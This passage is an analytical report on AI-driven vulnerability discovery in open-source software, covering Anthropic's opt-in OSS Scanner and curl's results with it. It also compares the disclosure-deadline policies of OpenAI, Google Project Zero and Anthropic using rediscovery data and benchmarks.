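People can make up for much of this. Aisle, a security company that searches for flaws with AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual. Its employees have also written dozens of changes to curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for the company and credits skilled people as well as the accuracy of the findings. But this kind of help is slow to scale, because an AI developer with findings in 680 projects would need engineers who understand many different programs.

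### Paying for maintainers' time

Money could buy some of that help. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it committed about $100 million in usage credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to CSO Online (2026). Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process and triage reports.

The donations are small next to the credits, which mainly pay for more searching. Divided among the 5,087 reports, the $4 million in donations would come to just under $800 each. That would cover a few hours of a skilled engineer's time, perhaps enough to assess a report but often not enough to fix a difficult flaw. This comparison is rough because the donations are not payments per report.

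Payment works best when a maintainer wants to spend more time on the project and only lacks the income. It helps less if the maintainer has another job, and a paid newcomer may need months to learn the code. It would make sense for finders to contribute more money as they send more reports, which would give them a reason to leave out trivial ones.

### Scanning only the projects that ask

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner on 8 October. Maintainers apply to join, and Anthropic then scans their code from time to time and sends them the results without human review. Maintainers can say which parts to test, how to rate severity and what sort of patches they want, and they can pause the reports or leave.

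Unreviewed reports from the scanner have no 90-day deadline, although one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. This is fair to maintainers, who haven't agreed that the flaw is real, but a real but unreviewed flaw can stay open indefinitely.

Anthropic had 97 findings from an early version of the scanner assessed by penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 85 met the standard Anthropic uses for its ordinary reports, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false. Pogorelec also quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's raw reports as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Arapov especially liked reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them at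 once.

Curl's results look much worse. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the project joined at the end of October and received a single automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Anthropic's analysis had rated one medium severity and the rest low. The curl team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

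These results are compatible. The testers looked only at findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, across 48 projects, whereas curl is an old and heavily examined program in which the scanner found mostly minor problems. Curl had also just become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, so Stenberg thinks the reports are of high quality but use the word "vulnerability" far too readily. He also says that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

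The same scanner had already found a much more important flaw, which an Anthropic researcher reported on 15 September. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Stenberg calls it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A project that turned off the scanner to avoid minor findings could miss a similar flaw, unless Anthropic reported it through its ordinary process.

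An opt-in service gives maintainers a choice, but it leaves out those who are most overloaded. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as built for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Other projects have to wait for human review, which was already too slow.

### Agreeing a pace, and what waits meanwhile

Anthropic says in its policy that it doesn't send large numbers of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Stenberg similarly advises anyone with several findings to ask the team how it wants to receive the rest. In May, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic also sent curl 45 reports in one email. This doesn't clearly break the rule, because the project had asked for them, but Stenberg then spread them over several days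 to spare the team, which Anthropic could easily have done for him.

Agreeing on a pace takes little effort and should come before the other remedies, but it limits only the finder who agrees to it. Curl gets reports from many people with capable models, and Stenberg expects that some of them would have found most of the 45 anyway. If Anthropic delays its reports, other people may send reports in their place.

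Meanwhile, real flaws stay in the code. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed vulnerabilities that it estimated to be of high or critical severity. In June, Garrity estimated that the whole backlog of candidates would take about 2.4 years to work through at the pace up to then. Between May and November, Claude added 14,947 candidates, while the outside firms reviewed 4,476. At that rate, the firms would need over three years to review the candidates now waiting, even if Claude found nothing new.

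Other people find some of these flaws in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. But an attacker who found one of these flaws would not have told the maintainer.

The sensible compromise is to send confirmed serious flaws promptly and hold back minor ones until a project can handle them. This still depends on human review, because the model's severity ratings are too high to be used for prioritizing reports. It would also help if finders regularly published how many confirmed serious flaws they were holding back. Anthropic gave that number in May, but when it published its November totals, it wrote only that there were "many additional bugs".

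## When to make the details public

Once a maintainer has the report, the finder has to decide when to publish the details. OpenAI, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic each follow a different rule. Project Zero and Anthropic announced new rules within three days of each other in November 2026.

### The three rules

OpenAI does "not commit to strict publication timelines" and usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's explicit consent. Without consent, it may publish if it has credible evidence of active exploitation, if contacting the vendor seems futile, if the vendor hasn't acted diligently or probably won't, or if the law requires it. It may also publish when this is essential to protect the public interest or the rights, safety or property of OpenAI, its users or third parties, and sometimes when it disagrees with the vendor about severity or patching. These last grounds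 are so broad that the list rules out very little.

Project Zero publishes a flaw's details a fixed number of days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), announced on 13 November, sets the period at 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The team publishes earlier if the vendor asks or if somebody else has already released the details, and after seven days if attackers are exploiting the flaw. It has made five exceptions in 12 years, including one for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors, which it published after 216 days.

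From 2021 until November, a vendor who fixed a flaw within 90 days got another 30 days before the details were published. That extension has ended, as has a 14-day grace period for vendors who were nearly ready. Project Zero had already tried a fixed 90-day wait in 2020, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported at the time.

For reports sent from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. The old limit was 90 days for all flaws. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator and then publishes when the deadline expires.

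The deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is seven days, regardless of how the maintainer rates them. It can be extended by another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. For flaws in critical infrastructure, or ones that require a change to an internet standard, Anthropic agrees on a separate timetable with the vendor.

Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. Garrity complained about an earlier version of this policy, which promised both to publish details as soon as a patch came out and to wait. The two promises are compatible if Anthropic publishes twice, first a notice that a flaw exists and has been fixed, and later the details that would help someone exploit it. But the policy doesn't define what the first notice contains.

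### One flaw under each rule

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw on 1 March 2027 and nobody is exploiting it. The table gives the publication dates both if the maintainer releases a patch on day 20 and if no patch appears.

| Finder | Patch on 21 March | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No set date; normally when the vendor agrees | No set date; possible if OpenAI thinks the vendor isn't acting diligently |
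| Project Zero | Full details on 30 April (day 60) | Full details on 30 April (day 60) |
| Anthropic | First notice from 21 March; full details around 20 April (day 50) | Publication on 31 March (day 30), or 14 April with an extension |

If the maintainer hasn't replied by 16 March, Anthropic's coordinator has only 15 days to find someone who can fix the flaw. CERT/CC typically allows 45 days, so it would have to work unusually fast or Anthropic would publish first. It is also unclear how much Anthropic would publish on 31 March, because its waiting period for releasing full details begins once there is a patch, and in this case there isn't one.

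Project Zero's new 60-day rule gives a vendor that patches this quickly more time before the details are published. The old rule would have released them on 20 April, 30 days after the patch. A vendor gets less time under the new rule only if it patches after day 30, and the rule doesn't become stricter for everyone until 2028.

Big Sleep may not follow Project Zero's new rule. Willis included Big Sleep in Project Zero's 2025 trial, but neither the new policy nor Silvanovich's announcement of it mentions Big Sleep. Google's *A summer of security* refers only to the company's "industry-standard disclosure process". Google's company-wide policy still allows 90 days, or less if the vendor releases a fix sooner. If Big Sleep follows that policy, the unpatched flaw in the example would become public on 1 June instead of 30 April. Day 90 is Sunday 30 May and the Monday is a US public holiday, so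 Google would move the deadline to the next working day.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The main argument for shorter deadlines is that an attacker may rediscover the flaw. If that is likely, keeping the flaw private protects users less and lets the vendor leave them exposed for longer.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders discover the same flaws. One, by the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, examined a private group's collection of zero-day flaws and their exploits. According to CyberScoop, RAND found that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of such a collection after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warned that the collection was small and possibly unusual.

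*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found duplicate reports for 12.7% of 2,679 vulnerabilities, mostly serious ones, in Chrome, Android, Firefox and the encryption library OpenSSL. The studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. A group that sells or uses exploits has reason to collect flaws that others will miss, whereas *Taking Stock* counted any two parties who reported the same bug, including Google's own automated tests.

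A yearly rediscovery rate has to be converted to a rate for the length of the deadline. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day and *p* is the chance over a year, the chance over *t* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/365). The table applies this formula to the 2017 figures and to a hypothetical rate of 50%, and compares the results with what Herr and colleagues measured after one and three months.

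| Yearly rate | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7%, spread evenly | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Chrome, 10.2%, spread evenly | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Chrome, 10.2%, as measured | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| Android, 21.9%, spread evenly | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Android, 21.9%, as measured | 20.2% | 13.9% |
| Invented example, 50%, spread evenly | 15.7% | 5.5% |

The even spread does not fit Chrome and Android well, because most of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. Shortening the deadline from 90 days to 30 can prevent harm only from rediscoveries in the last 60 of those 90 days, which affected 2.6% of the Chrome flaws and 6.3% of the Android ones. The larger number in the first month came too early for either deadline to help.

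The data probably understate later rediscovery, since people have little reason to report a bug after its patch comes out. The data also omit rediscovery by attackers, who don't file reports. Still, the pattern suggests that a vendor who fixes a flaw in a week protects users much better than one who barely meets a 30-day deadline.

These figures predate AI discovery, and recent benchmarks give some idea of what has changed. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten models below the frontier could find 95 real vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes, and all ten together found 84. Three cheap models found 70 in a combined twelve passes, for $66. Chance also played a large part, since a single pass found on average only 68% of what the same model found in four.

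*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) set a harder test, giving three models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The best model found three, another found one and the last found none. Both benchmarks start with code known to contain a flaw, so neither measures how likely a stranger is to search the same code next month. They do show that a flaw may not be safe even if it took a frontier model to find it first.

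The best field evidence comes from the Linux kernel. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle its security reports, said in a comment reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that the team was getting five to ten reports a day, most of them correct. Every day it also saw different people report the same bug, which had "never happened before". If that means at least one duplicate a day, at least a tenth of the reports were duplicates. This is a rough figure from one very heavily searched project.

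The Linux kernel's developers go further than Google or Anthropic. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells reporters to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find it at about the same time, "often on the same day". Reporters should keep only the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, private. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. A bug treated as public needs no disclosure deadline. This approach suits a project with many developers who can respond quickly, but it would be dangerous for a small library with one part-time maintainer.

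Anthropic and Project Zero both report that rediscovery is rising, but neither has said by how much. Anthropic probably could. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of its reports, and it could count the cases in which the maintainer already knew about the flaw from someone else. It could also give the number of days between the two discoveries, which would be more useful for setting a deadline than a yearly total.

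VulnCheck's figures on exploitation are less alarming. It finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that stayed roughly level while the number of records doubled. The average flaw is therefore no more likely to be exploited than before, but the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. At that rate, 50,000 records would include about 700 exploited flaws, and 100,000 would include about 1,400. The figure also mixes trivial bugs with serious ones and doesn't separate flaws that attackers found themselves from those they learned about through publication. It is a good reason to concentrate on the flaws attackers are likely to use, but weak evidence for or against any particular deadline.

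### Attackers who read patches, and faster fixes

The second argument is that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch. They compare the old code with the new and build an attack on anyone who hasn't updated. Silvanovich says language models have made this so fast that assuming no delay between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". Project Zero therefore sees little point in withholding details after a patch, and thinks doing so gives users a false sense of secrecy.

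This is a good argument for installing patches quickly, but it doesn't directly support giving vendors less time to write them. If users take two months to update, an earlier patch also lets attackers read it sooner. Users still gain overall if attackers would have found the flaw anyway, so this argument depends on the one about rediscovery.

Fixes often take longer to reach users than users realise. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a component's maker has a fix but the companies that use the component in their products haven't added it yet. For example, a phone's owner can't install a fix for its graphics chip until the phone's maker ships one. A disclosure deadline for the chip's maker puts no direct pressure on the phone's maker.

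Anthropic also argues that AI speeds up fixing, but by November maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws it had reported. Google Project Zero's record also suggests that fixing flaws within 30 days will be hard. It counted 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025 for which a grace period was available. Vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the following 14. Without the grace period, about 15% of the flaws would have become public before a fix was available, although some vendors presumably used the extra days only because they had them.

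### Objections from vendors and maintainers

The vendors that Project Zero consulted mainly feared that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws, and Silvanovich largely accepts this. She thinks secrecy is losing its value but still helps in the short term, so the deadline falls in steps over 14 months. She also encourages vendors to prepare defences other than patches, such as temporarily disabling the vulnerable part of a program.

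Vendors also warned that they would fix flaws with short deadlines before more serious flaws that had none. Project Zero hopes that vendors will eventually become fast enough to fix everything quickly. Earlier, it argued that more researchers should set deadlines, so that vendors would have to prioritise by impact again. Neither answer helps much at present. If every finder sets a 30-day deadline and reports keep multiplying, vendors will still be unable to meet every deadline and will have to choose which flaws to fix late.

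Another worry was that some vendors would see the deadline as impossible and stop trying. The gradual schedule is a reasonable answer for large companies, which can hire people and automate their testing before 2028. It also helps that vendors know the exact dates in advance and don't have to negotiate over each bug.

Volunteers are in a worse position because they can't hire anyone. Anthropic admits that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. In return, it offers guidance and, where possible, a patch with each report, an agreed pace for large batches, and six months of free access to Claude for eligible open-source developers. The agreed pace is probably the most valuable, because the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report. But if Anthropic holds a report back for two months and then sets a 30-day deadline, the flaw stays open for as long as it did under the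 old rule, and the maintainer doesn't know about it for most of that time.

### Where Google and Anthropic disagree

Anthropic gives minor flaws 15 more days than serious ones, while Project Zero treats them alike. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave to Herr and colleagues suggest that severity and discovery may be related, since researchers rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe bugs, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

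Severity would matter to the deadline even if it had no effect on discovery, because the expected harm from waiting depends on how much damage a flaw could do as well as how likely that damage is. Anthropic's tiers therefore make sense for a company that reports flaws of every severity. Project Zero needs tiers less because it reports only flaws with a substantial impact. A practical weakness of Anthropic's tiers is that a maintainer can gain 15 days by calling a high-severity flaw medium, since Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on severity.

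They also disagree about whether to wait after a patch. Anthropic keeps a 30-day buffer so that users can update before exploitation details are public. It may shorten the buffer if the details are already out, or if publishing would help defenders stop attacks. Project Zero has no buffer, so if a vendor patches on the last day, the details are published almost at once. A vendor who patches early still gets a delay, which is a useful incentive to do so.

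Project Zero is right that a skilled attacker with a good model won't wait for the details to be published. Less capable attackers may wait, and a clear explanation with a working proof of concept saves them effort. Defenders also need the details to test whether a patch works and to detect attacks. For software that updates itself within days, there is little reason to delay publication. For hospital equipment or factory controls, Anthropic's buffer seems safer, though 30 days may still be too short.

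### Deadlines that passed without publication

A deadline puts pressure on a vendor only if the vendor expects the finder to keep it. Project Zero has kept its deadlines, and by July 2025 it had published 95 flaws before a patch was available. Anthropic's record is weaker. About three weeks after its ledger appeared in May 2026, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days.

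When Anthropic announced the shorter deadlines in November, it acknowledged that it was still holding high- and critical-severity reports that had passed the old deadline. It gave those maintainers 30 more days, after which it would publish the reports on its dashboard. It didn't say how many reports there were. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

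Anthropic's policy allowed it to withhold details past the deadline, since the policy sets out aims and permits exceptions for security reasons. Withholding them may have been right in some cases, because publishing many serious unfixed flaws at once would have helped attackers. But Anthropic could have explained its reasons and published the number of overdue reports without naming the software. If a 90-day deadline passes without consequence, maintainers have little reason to take a 30-day deadline seriously.

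The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, and Zorz notes that Anthropic didn't say which deadline does. This could matter a great deal, because most of Anthropic's reports so far haven't gone through the outside firms' check, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of those its own staff reviewed.

### What a finder can publish early

A finder can say that a flaw exists without explaining it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published a short notice listing the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, within about a week of reporting each flaw. The notice is meant to warn companies that build the product into their own, so that they can ask about the fix and prepare to ship it.

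Willis says these notices won't help attackers, because they contain no technical details and everyone already knows that complex software has flaws. This is convincing for something like Android, which attackers search anyway, but less so for a small, obscure library, where a notice might prompt somebody to use a model to search a few thousand lines of code. Willis also concedes that the notices bring unwelcome attention and little benefit to vendors whose products nobody else builds on.

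Anthropic's ledger reveals much less. Anthropic hashes each finding with SHA-3-512, a standard function that nobody can practically reverse to recover the text. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different hash, so altered details would not match the original hash. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. After Anthropic sends the report, it adds the finding's status, severity ratings and date of discovery. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes. Users of the affected software therefore get no warning from the ledger, but outsiders can see how long findings have been waiting. Garrity used the ledger to count the overdue ones.

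The hashes prove slightly less about timing than they seem to, because the date beside each one comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first appeared on the page. To prove that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain day, someone else needs a copy of the ledger saved by then.
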